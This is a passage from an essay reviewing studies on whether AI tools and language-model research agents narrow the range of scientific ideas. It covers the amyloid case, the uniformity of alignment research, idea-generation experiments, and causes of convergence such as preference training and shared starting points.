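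For most of that time they had little success. Several drugs that blocked amyloid production failed, and two of them, semagacestat and verubecestat, seemed to make some patients worse. Holmes and colleagues (2008) examined the brains of eight people who had received an experimental amyloid vaccine. Some had almost no plaques left but had developed severe dementia before they died.

Critics say the field should have looked beyond amyloid much sooner. In 2019, the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT on interviews with more than two dozen scientists. Those with other theories said believers in amyloid had influenced which papers top journals published and who got grants and tenure.

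The defence is that amyloid was the best lead. Few rival theories had such strong support. Some families inherit early-onset Alzheimer's through mutations that affect either the protein that amyloid comes from or the enzyme that cuts it. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for that protein, and most develop amyloid plaques by middle age. In 2012, Jonsson and colleagues described a rare variant of the same gene that reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease.

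Later drug trials partly vindicated the defenders. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported a trial of an antibody that clears amyloid, with 1,795 participants. Over 18 months, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the 0.45-point difference, and the drug caused brain swelling in about one patient in eight. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline. A third, gantenerumab, did not slow it significantly, and it removed less amyloid than its developers had expected.

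These results make it hard to maintain that amyloid was a dead end, but they don't show that the field divided its effort well. In the ten-worker example, putting everyone on approach A was a mistake even though A was the more promising approach. Whether the field made a similar mistake depends on how many people were working on something else and whether a few more would have found anything. We can't test the second, because that would require rerunning the past thirty years.

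The case also shows why a field may not move on when its main approach keeps failing. Each failed trial had several possible explanations besides a wrong hypothesis, such as a drug that was too weak or patients who had started it too late. The lecanemab result suggests that some of these explanations were correct, but at the time nobody could tell them from excuses for a bad theory.

### Is human alignment research too uniform?

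The debate about uniformity in alignment research rests mostly on researchers' own impressions. Critics commonly complain that people in the field expect newcomers to accept much of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, before taking them seriously. Insiders then avoid repeating old arguments, but they may also share the mistakes in those works. As an example, critics cite Ben Garfinkel's argument that the classic case for a sudden jump in AI capability conflated a jump to human-level AI with a jump from there to superintelligence.

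Others deny that the field is so uniform. Many prominent researchers, including Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, know these views well and accept only parts of them. Some began working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*. Some people even complain of the opposite, that alignment researchers pursue such separate visions that they seldom build on one another's results.

Another reply is that researchers have converged and that this is a good sign. The alignment researcher John Wentworth said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had come from very different directions and ended up on essentially the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He thinks people's views tend to converge the longer they stay in the field. On this view, newcomers see many possible approaches and discover only with time that most of them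 run into the same few obstacles.

If three people did reach the same problem independently, that is evidence that it matters. But alignment researchers read and argue with one another for years, and their views would also converge if they were just absorbing the opinions around them. Wentworth's example is also about the choice of problem, and people who agree on a problem can still approach it in different ways.

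The reply is weaker for copies of a single AI model, which all start in the same place unless someone varies their starting points.

### Has AI narrowed science so far?

Scientists were using AI methods decades before AI agents could run experiments. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. It picked out 310,957, or 0.75% of the total, and did well when experts checked a sample.

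Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

To compare the spread of topics, the team computed an embedding of each paper, drew random batches of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The median width was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. They covered a narrower region in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

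Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another, which they call follow-on engagement. It was 22% lower when the earlier work had used AI. They call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people build on a popular paper but take little notice of each other. Some of them probably duplicate one another's work, since the most similar pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were much more alike than the most similar pairs that did.

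The concentration comes from which topics scientists apply AI to. The amount of AI research a topic attracted was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to the topic's funding priority or the impact of its earlier work. This resembles the case of the chemical probes, where scientists also went where the tools worked. AI papers do not seem to lead to narrower research, since the papers that cite a typical AI paper cover slightly more ground (3.46%) than those that cite other papers.

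The study is observational, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their main comparison is also between two groups of papers, not between science with AI and science without it. Papers that share any one method may well be more alike than papers in general. For science as a whole to have narrowed, AI must have drawn scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied, and the 4.63% figure doesn't measure that. The figure describes a distance in an abstract space, not the share of topics that have disappeared.

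Most of the evidence also concerns older tools. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that process images. These tools analyse data on a question a scientist has already chosen. Large language models can also propose the question, but the study has only preliminary results for the period since 2023, which look similar to the earlier ones. The study also leaves out computer science, the field that includes most experimental alignment research.

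Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) studied over a million papers in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* and reached a more favourable conclusion. They counted a paper as creative if it was novel and highly cited, and found that papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity. The type of novelty depended on how scientists used AI. Those who applied an existing AI tool were especially likely to combine existing knowledge in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem more often introduced new terms.

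The two findings are compatible, since AI papers could be individually unusual and still cluster around the same data-rich topics. Their higher creativity scores may also partly reflect popularity, because citations count towards the score and, in Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers attract about twice as many citations a year as other papers.

Evidence on language models is more recent and mixed. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) analysed papers from three preprint repositories and found that researchers who wrote with the help of a language model published more and cited a more diverse literature. In large fields, by contrast, citations concentrate on famous papers. However, researchers who cite more diverse work may still study a narrow range of questions.

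Grant proposals reflect that choice more directly because they describe what a scientist plans to study. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues which suggests that proposals written with AI assistance are more likely to win NIH funding but less distinct from earlier research. If so, scientists have a reason to keep using AI to write proposals even if it makes their proposals more alike, and reviewers are favouring familiar work much as they did before language models.

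## Do language models keep proposing the same research ideas?

Most of the evidence so far concerns scientists who used AI as a tool and chose their own questions. Since 2024, several experiments have had a language model come up with the research idea, which is closer to what an automated researcher does.

### Many new ideas, few different ones

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto were the first to directly compare a language model with expert researchers. They recruited 104 language technology researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote an idea for a better way to prompt a language model, on one of seven topics such as safety or factual accuracy. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, produced ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written what, and 79 researchers scored them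 blind.

The reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas 4.84. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were too small to be conclusive. The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers placed it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

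The model also repeated itself a lot. Only about 200 of its 4,000 short ideas per topic (5%) were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of all the earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off.

The 5% figure depends on how many ideas someone asks for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) used the same procedure to generate 500 ideas per topic instead of 4,000, and 138 of them, or 28%, were distinct. Their topics were different, so the two runs are only roughly comparable, but together they suggest that the first 500 ideas include well over a hundred distinct ones and the next 3,500 add only about sixty more. A team that needs a few dozen ideas might hardly notice the repetition, but it would gain little by asking for thousands.

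People would also repeat themselves if they had to produce 4,000 ideas on one topic. The 2024 experiment had only 4 to 11 human ideas per topic, which is too few to measure how often they would do so.

The model's ideas could be rated highly novel despite their low diversity because the program removed duplicates and ranked the remaining ideas before reviewers saw any. Reviewers then compared each proposal with the literature they knew, not with the thousands of discarded ideas. People also seem to have stayed closer to existing research, since reviewers described their ideas as more grounded in it and more focused on the field's common problems and datasets. If researchers each built on different work, their ideas could be individually less novel but more varied than those of a model that keeps proposing the same thing.

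### Were the ideas as new as they looked?

A repetitive source of ideas could still be valuable if the ideas were unusually good or original. Two follow-up studies weaken that defence.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea from the earlier experiment. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

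| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's lead in novelty disappeared. Human ideas scored higher on all four measures, but with only 43 projects that could be chance. Scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and that difference is very unlikely to be chance. Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before the work usually predicted its score afterwards poorly. An agent that generates many ideas and keeps the most impressive ones may therefore discard variety without gaining much quality.

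To look for copying, Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts a total of 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume that each one had borrowed from existing papers and to find the source. The researchers who wrote the source papers then confirmed a serious overlap in 12 cases, or 24%. In seven of these, the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and in the other five a large part of it came from two or three papers. The figure rises to 36% if it includes claims that went unconfirmed because the source papers' writers couldn't be reached.

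One of the twelve was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal that Si, Yang and Hashimoto had published as an example. Their reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for the model's ideas. Its steps correspond to those of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, but with new names. For example, a "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". Neither the reviewers nor the program's automatic check for overlap had caught this.

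This experiment had no human proposals for comparison, so it can't show that models copy more than people do. Experts who expect copying may also be too ready to see it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the experts' score by at least two points on a five-point scale. Copying is still a problem for claims about variety as well as novelty, because if some apparently new ideas are existing methods under new names, some apparently different ideas could be the same method under two names.

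Gupta and Pruthi also compared variety directly. For each of 12 topics, they collected the titles of 100 human papers and up to 100 model proposals, and measured how far each group spread out from its centre. The model's titles had on average 0.76 times the spread of the human ones, even after the program had removed duplicates. Part of this difference may come from the model's habits in naming proposals, since a simple classifier using only the words in each title could tell the two groups apart 94.2% of the time.

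### Which kinds of idea do models propose?

A duplicate rate can show that ideas are alike, but not which kinds are missing. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied this on a much larger scale. Their method had five steps:

1. They collected 11,683 papers from 2023 to 2026, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*.
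2. A language model extracted the central idea of each paper and rewrote it as a motivation and a method.
3. A language model picked out the earlier papers that had most directly shaped that idea, about six for each paper.
4. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea, also as a motivation and a method.
5. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted every human and model idea into one of seven motives and one of seven methods.

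Each of the seven motives is a reason why a study is worth doing. A study might resolve a contradiction, explain something unexplained, drop an unrealistic assumption, supply missing evidence, reduce a risk of failure, overcome a shortage of resources, or connect separate lines of work (the "bridge" motive). The methods are synthesis, extending earlier work to new conditions, making something more robust, formal derivation, systematic measurement, building a tool or system, and optimisation. Two of the researchers checked the sorting on 150 papers. Their agreement with GPT-5.4-mini was 0.84 for motives and 0.81 for methods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

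The table gives results for the nine models. Evenness is entropy divided by its maximum, as before, and the effective numbers are calculated from it.

| | Human papers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas with a bridge motive | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Ideas with synthesis as the method | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Evenness of motives | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Effective number of motives, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
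| Evenness of methods | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |

Every model's ideas covered a narrower range of methods and motives than the human papers did, but the gap was much larger for motives, the reasons a study seemed worth doing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the human papers in its range of methods (5.5 against 6.0).

The gap was also larger in machine learning, the field closest to experimental alignment research. The bridge motive accounted for 14.0% of human ideas and 58.7% to 82.3% of model ideas in that field. In *Nature Communications*, it accounted for 10.2% of human ideas and 24.3% to 54.2% of model ideas.

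Chen, Zhao and Cohan had GPT-5.4-mini summarize each idea from the human papers and two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one sentence without technical details. They then compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" for 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. "Replace" was more common in human ideas (9.13%, compared with 0.92% for the models), as was "decouple" (2.33%, compared with 0.21%). The models typically combined a popular technique with something related, while people were more likely to find one component or assumption that was causing trouble and change it.

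Someone who reads one proposal at a time could miss this kind of narrowness, because it need not make any single idea look bad. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones and less generic, yet nearly half of Claude's ideas had the bridge motive.

More reasoning made the problem worse. Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested two models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. With thinking on, the share of bridge motives rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen3-8B's effective number of motives fell from 3.6 to 2.5. In *Nature Communications*, however, both models' methods were spread slightly more evenly with thinking on.

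More powerful models didn't have a wider range of motives either. The experiment included a weaker and a stronger model from each of three families (GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4), and in every family the stronger model's motives were less evenly distributed. The differences between developers were larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most evenly distributed motives, and GPT-OSS-120B had the least. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, an earlier paper by Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, also found that Claude-2 produced more diverse ideas than the other models it tested.

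### Is the comparison fair?

There are three reasons to think that this experiment exaggerates the gap.

The experiment compares thousands of teams of authors with one model at a time, so it doesn't show that a model has a narrower range than an individual researcher. A single laboratory has its own habits, and its papers would probably also look narrow next to the whole literature. The comparison is reasonable for a future in which copies of one model replace a research community. Pooling the nine models' ideas wouldn't remove the gap, because at least 47.1% of each model's ideas have a bridge motive, and the same would be true of any mixture.

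The human ideas had also survived a long selection process. Researchers had time to drop ideas that didn't work, and reviewers and editors rejected others. If reviewers are hard on papers that merely combine known techniques, people may have many more bridging ideas than they publish. Selection could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. If people's initial ideas had a bridge motive 47.1% of the time, like those of the least bridge-prone model, bridging ideas would have to be published at less than a sixth of the rate of other ideas for their share among published papers to be 12.1%.

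The task itself is a more serious concern. The models saw about six papers whose main connection was that a later paper had drawn on them. The prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and told it to identify gaps across the papers, so it is unsurprising that a model would propose connecting them. The human ideas came from a different prompt, which asked what was innovative about a finished paper and how it departed from earlier work. A researcher given only the six abstracts and the same instructions might also propose connecting them, but the experiment didn't test this.

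Chen, Zhao and Cohan partly addressed this by replacing "synthesizing" in the prompt with more neutral words. The share of bridge motives fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the new prompt still told the models to analyse a set of papers, find gaps and rely only on those papers, so the change tested the effect of the wording more than that of the task. In another test on 1,000 of the papers, the models worked from summaries of the full texts instead of the abstracts, and bridging became more common for both models.

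A better test leaves out the earlier papers. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) gave models only the title of a US National Science Foundation grant, asked for a research proposal, and sorted the proposals into the same seven methods. Qwen3-8B's proposals covered an effective 5.2 methods, compared with 4.2 when the same model worked from related papers in Chen, Zhao and Cohan's experiment. GPT-4.1's covered 5.5. After Kargupta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to vary how adventurous it was, its proposals covered 6.6, compared with 6.0 for the human papers.

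This suggests that a good part of the narrowness in methods came from giving the models a small set of papers. It doesn't prove that the gap had closed, because the two experiments used different research problems and Kargupta and colleagues did not measure the range of the human proposals. They also didn't classify motives, where the gap was largest.

The models looked much narrower when their proposals were sorted by type of contribution instead. Qwen3-8B covered an effective 2.6 of seven types, GPT-4.1 covered 3.1 and the trained model 3.0. A model can therefore look almost as varied as possible under one set of categories and repetitive under another. Without a figure for proposals written by people, it is unclear whether three types is few for grant proposals in computing, engineering and mathematics.

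The models probably do tend to propose bridges, but how strongly they do so in ordinary use is uncertain. Chen, Zhao and Cohan's figures may be a fair guide to the first ideas of an automated researcher that starts by reading a handful of related papers, because the models in their experiment started in much the same way. The figures are a weaker guide to the ideas of an agent that starts from an open problem and experimental results.

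### Agents that can search the literature

An agent can look up more papers, criticise its own ideas and revise them, which might produce a wider range. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested this with 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology. The ideas came from five models, including GPT-5.4, in five set-ups. The simplest was a single prompt. The others let the model search for papers and then improve its ideas, for example through repeated self-criticism, discussion among several agents, or a tournament between competing hypotheses. Each run started from five related papers, and all the prompts asked for novelty.

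Tang and Yang turned each idea into an embedding and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The agents' ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. None of the five set-ups or five models matched the human papers. GPT-5.4's ideas were the narrowest, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the corresponding human papers.

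A difference of 7.5% seems small next to the results of Chen, Zhao and Cohan, but the two experiments measure different things. An embedding mostly reflects an idea's subject, which the starting papers largely determined here. The seven motives are meant to be independent of subject. Two proposals to integrate separate methods, one for batteries and one for cancer treatment, would have very different embeddings but the same motive. The agents could therefore cover nearly as many subjects as people while approaching them in fewer ways.

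Even the 7.5% may have more than one cause. Ideas that each draw on five papers will tend to fall between those papers in embedding space, so they are less spread out than the papers themselves. Human papers also build on several earlier ones, but their authors choose which ones and have usually read many more. Model ideas also share a format that could make their embeddings more alike.

The agents' ideas stayed closer to their five starting papers than later human research did, with an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for human papers that cited at least one of the five. This comparison is biased in the humans' favour, since a paper may cite another for a minor point and be about something else. The differences between the agent set-ups are more informative. Agent Laboratory, in which several agents discuss a proposal and the prompt asks for something "unlike anything seen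 before", moved furthest from the starting papers (0.382), but its ideas were also the most similar to one another of any set-up (0.541). Telling agents to be original seems to have moved their ideas further from the starting papers in much the same direction.

Studies of other kinds of ideas also find less variety in models' output. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human ideas with ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 in five datasets, on tasks such as inventing sustainable businesses. The models' ideas were less diverse in all five, but the difference ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. Because the gap varies so much between tasks, results on business ideas can't show how large it would be in research.

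Researchers who ask a model for advice separately can also receive overlapping ideas. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one future direction to each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. Four received an idea that overlapped with someone else's, even though the suggestions fitted their recipients much better than the other researchers. Only four people were affected, and some of them might have chosen similar projects anyway.

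Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each of the agents' ideas into a research question and one or more methods, then compared these with the five starting papers. The ideas contained new methods 90.4% of the time, but new research questions only 10.5% of the time. The agents almost always kept the existing question in computer science, engineering and the natural sciences, and asked new ones more often in sociology and business. Most human papers may also take their question from earlier work, so this result doesn't show that agents are worse than people at finding questions. But if agents behave this way in alignment research, they will try new methods on the problems people give them and seldom propose new problems.

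## Why do the ideas converge, and do more models or more agents help?

Language models' ideas could cluster because of how developers train the models, how people prompt them, or how copies of a model work together. The cause determines what would help. A model that could propose many approaches but rarely does may only need a different prompt. If every company's models favour the same approaches, a team that combines them will still explore a narrow range of ideas.

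### Repeated draws from one distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. When copies of a model get the same prompt, their answers are repeated draws from the same distribution. If a few answers have most of the probability, the copies will keep giving them. This tendency of a trained model to repeat its most typical answers is called mode collapse.

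Ten copies of a model can all miss an approach that the model sometimes proposes. In the earlier example, seven of ten workers should be on approach A and three on approach B. If a model picks A 90% of the time, ten copies choosing independently would all pick A in 35% of cases. If it picks A 97% of the time, they would all do so in 74% of cases.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, may not make a model's ideas more varied. If a choice depended on a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would turn a 90–10 split into 75–25. But a research idea takes hundreds of tokens to write down, and randomness in each of them can change the wording without changing the idea. Too much randomness also makes the text incoherent.

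Temperature seems to make little difference to the variety of ideas. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that models still gave similar answers to open-ended requests at high temperatures. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), teams of three agents wrote research proposals at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The average Vendi scores for one type of team were 3.39, 3.09 and 3.45, so the least random setting gave almost as much variety as the most random.

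Jiang and colleagues tried a different sampling method, min-p, which allows a high temperature but excludes tokens far less likely than the most likely one. 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. However, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity from it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether other ways of prompting or sampling would help.

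The chat format may be one reason the ideas converge. Chat software wraps each request in a fixed template with markers that show who is speaking, and Yun and colleagues found that these markers considerably narrow the range of a model's answers.

### Preference training and typical answers

Developers usually follow a model's initial training on text with preference training, which uses human or AI judgements of which answers are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this causes mode collapse because people tend to favour text that is familiar and predictable. They call this typicality bias, and describe it with a formula. Leaving out random noise, the reward for an answer $y$ to a given request is

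$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \log p(y).$$

Here $U(y)$ is the answer's true quality, $p(y)$ is the probability that the model would have given that answer before preference training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of this preference may not be bias, since helpfulness covers more than correctness and typical text may also be clearer.

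Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training would give each answer a new probability $q(y)$, where

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{U(y)/\beta}.$$

When several answers are equally good, the last term is the same for all of them and only the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ matters. Suppose a model gives three equally good answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before training. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3, and training changes the probabilities to 78%, 17% and 5%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9 with no gain in quality.

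This bias could matter a lot for research ideas, because many look about equally promising before anyone runs an experiment, and typicality would then determine which ones the model favors. But the ratings were of general-purpose answers, so we don't know how strong the bias is for research proposals. The formula also allows convergence without any bias. If one answer is much better than the others, training will concentrate on it, as it should.

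AI judges, which developers often use in place of people, may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with automated judges' scores. The scores matched the human ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally good. Some of this drop is inevitable, because any correlation weakens when the differences between items shrink. Still, if a judge scores equally good answers differently, a model trained on those scores will learn to favour one answer for no good reason.

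Not all further training has this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Depending on the model and the data, answers were either less or more varied than the target, and fine-tuning could correct either problem. The same paper acknowledges that preference training has reduced diversity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also attributes mode collapse to training that concentrates probability on a few preferred answers.

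The lost variety also seems recoverable. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, they recovered about two-thirds of the original model's diversity in creative writing. So preference training appears to change which ideas a model gives by default more than which ideas it can produce.

### A shared starting point and fixation

People in a group also differ in what they know, whereas every copy of a model draws on the same merged knowledge. One person may know about birdwatching and another about software, and their ideas differ partly for that reason. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) call this division of knowledge "knowledge partitioning". They contrast the lack of it with fixation, in which someone's early ideas constrain the later ones. A model is open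 to fixation because everything it has already written affects the probabilities of what it writes next.

To separate the two, they asked 99 people and 99 independent sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted the ideas by exercise context, psychological need and type of product, with 28 categories in all. The variety of first ideas across participants reflects where they start, while the rate at which each participant adds new categories over the ten ideas reflects fixation.

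The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Each idea belongs to three categories, so ten identical ideas would cover three. Nearly all the GPT-5.6 Sol sessions therefore started with ideas in the same categories.

Fixation, by contrast, was no worse in GPT-4o than in people. For both, each extra idea added about 1.02 new categories out of a possible three. So in this experiment, the model was less varied than the group of people because its sessions started out alike, not because it ran out of variety faster.

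Deng and colleagues then gave each GPT-4o session a different persona chosen at random from a large collection, such as an ink chemist or a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The first ideas from ten such sessions covered 14.1 categories, about as many as the first ideas from ten people. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs helped less (12.3 categories), perhaps because the model associates such people with one another. These results are good evidence that the shared starting point was a cause of the convergence, and that the model had the knowledge to start elsewhere. However, a persona also increased fixation, because it stayed in the prompt and influenced every idea in the session.

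These results may not carry over fully to alignment research. Crowd workers have very different lives, and anyone can suggest a fitness product. Alignment researchers have read many of the same papers, so their first ideas might be more alike too. A persona unrelated to alignment may also produce proposals that are varied but useless.

The experiment also suggests that embeddings exaggerate how alike models' ideas are. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because a model described both in terms of sensors and an app, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37. Deng and colleagues found a gap between people and GPT-4o that was two to three times as large with embeddings as with categories.

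### Learning from experimental results

An automated researcher can also learn from experiments instead of people's preferences. This should weaken the bias towards typical answers, because sounding familiar doesn't improve an idea's results. But learning from experiments can also make its ideas converge, as Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*.

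They built a system that turns a model's written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score. The two tasks were to improve the training of a small language model and to improve a method for teaching a model mathematical reasoning. They then used the scores to train the model Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Over 40 rounds of training on the mathematics task, the ideas' average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best result in each round went up and down without a clear trend. On the other task, the number of ideas that were one of two simple changes (replacing one standard component with another, or averaging saved versions of the model) rose from 51 of 128 in the initial round to 119 of 128 by round 68.

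The scoring helps explain this. An idea got zero if its code failed, and ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. For example, a simple idea that runs 90% of the time and scores 50% when it runs would average 45%, while an ambitious one that runs 30% of the time and scores 65% when it runs would average 19.5%, so training would favour the simple idea. A researcher who can make many attempts and keep the best would prefer the ambitious one.

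This is a reason to be careful about training research agents on their average results, but the evidence comes from only one model and two tasks. Si and colleagues tried penalizing similar ideas, saw no clear early gain and ended the run, so they didn't establish whether a longer run or a different penalty would work. An agent that writes better code would fail less often on ambitious ideas, which should weaken the pressure to avoid them.

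### Do different companies' models differ enough?

If copies of one model share a starting point, using several companies' models might help. It would help less if the companies' training data and methods have made their models alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may be alike because companies use overlapping data or train on text from one another's models, but they could not establish the cause.

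Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the same embedding model as the original experiment, found that two answers to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 when they expressed different ideas. The least similar pairs of models in the original experiment averaged 0.71, about what one would expect if their ideas were different. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, so they probably had more ideas in common.

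Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 models would appear if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The models' answers therefore overlap, but still depend partly on which model wrote them.

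Some of the overlap may come from models reproducing human habits. When Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original experiment's models, 90.2% compared time to a river, as people have done since the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of what crowd workers submitted.

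Different models could all suggest the standard approaches in the alignment literature, and using several companies' models wouldn't correct that. Human researchers might have the same habit, though. In the experiment by Chen, Zhao and Cohan, all nine models proposed connecting separate lines of work much more often than human papers did.

Better prompts don't necessarily make different models' ideas less alike either. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five companies on 81 design problems and variations on them, using 25 prompts. Most of the prompts followed methods that people use to escape familiar ideas, such as brainstorming. Simple prompts could make individual solutions more original, but the different models' solutions remained alike.

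Even so, mixing models can help. Chen, Tong and colleagues had teams of three agents, one each from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, discuss a topic and write a proposal. On average, 50 proposals on the same topic had a Vendi score of 3.40, compared with 2.76 when all three agents were DeepSeek-V3. The mixed teams scored higher on 19 of 20 topics. The comparison didn't include teams made up only of GPT-4o or only of Claude Sonnet 4, so one of those models might simply be more varied than DeepSeek-V3.

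That experiment told the agents to act as first-year doctoral students. In a smaller experiment with five topics, mixing models raised the Vendi score of teams of experts from different fields by 34% but lowered the score of student teams by 4%. The mixed teams wrote only 25 proposals per topic, while the teams they were compared with wrote 50. Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of proposals, so the smaller experiment probably understates the benefit of mixing.

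### What happens when more agents join a discussion?

Chen, Tong and colleagues used copies of DeepSeek-V3 for most of their experiments. The agents in a team discussed one of 20 machine learning topics, such as robotics, over several rounds and then wrote one research proposal. Each type of team held 50 separate discussions on every topic, producing 1,000 proposals.

Increasing the team from three agents to seven barely raised the average Vendi score for a topic, from 3.09 to 3.32, and the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Chen, Tong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that new agents increasingly overlap with those already in the team. They ruled out that the topics had run out of ideas, because the score rose on 17 of the 20 topics.

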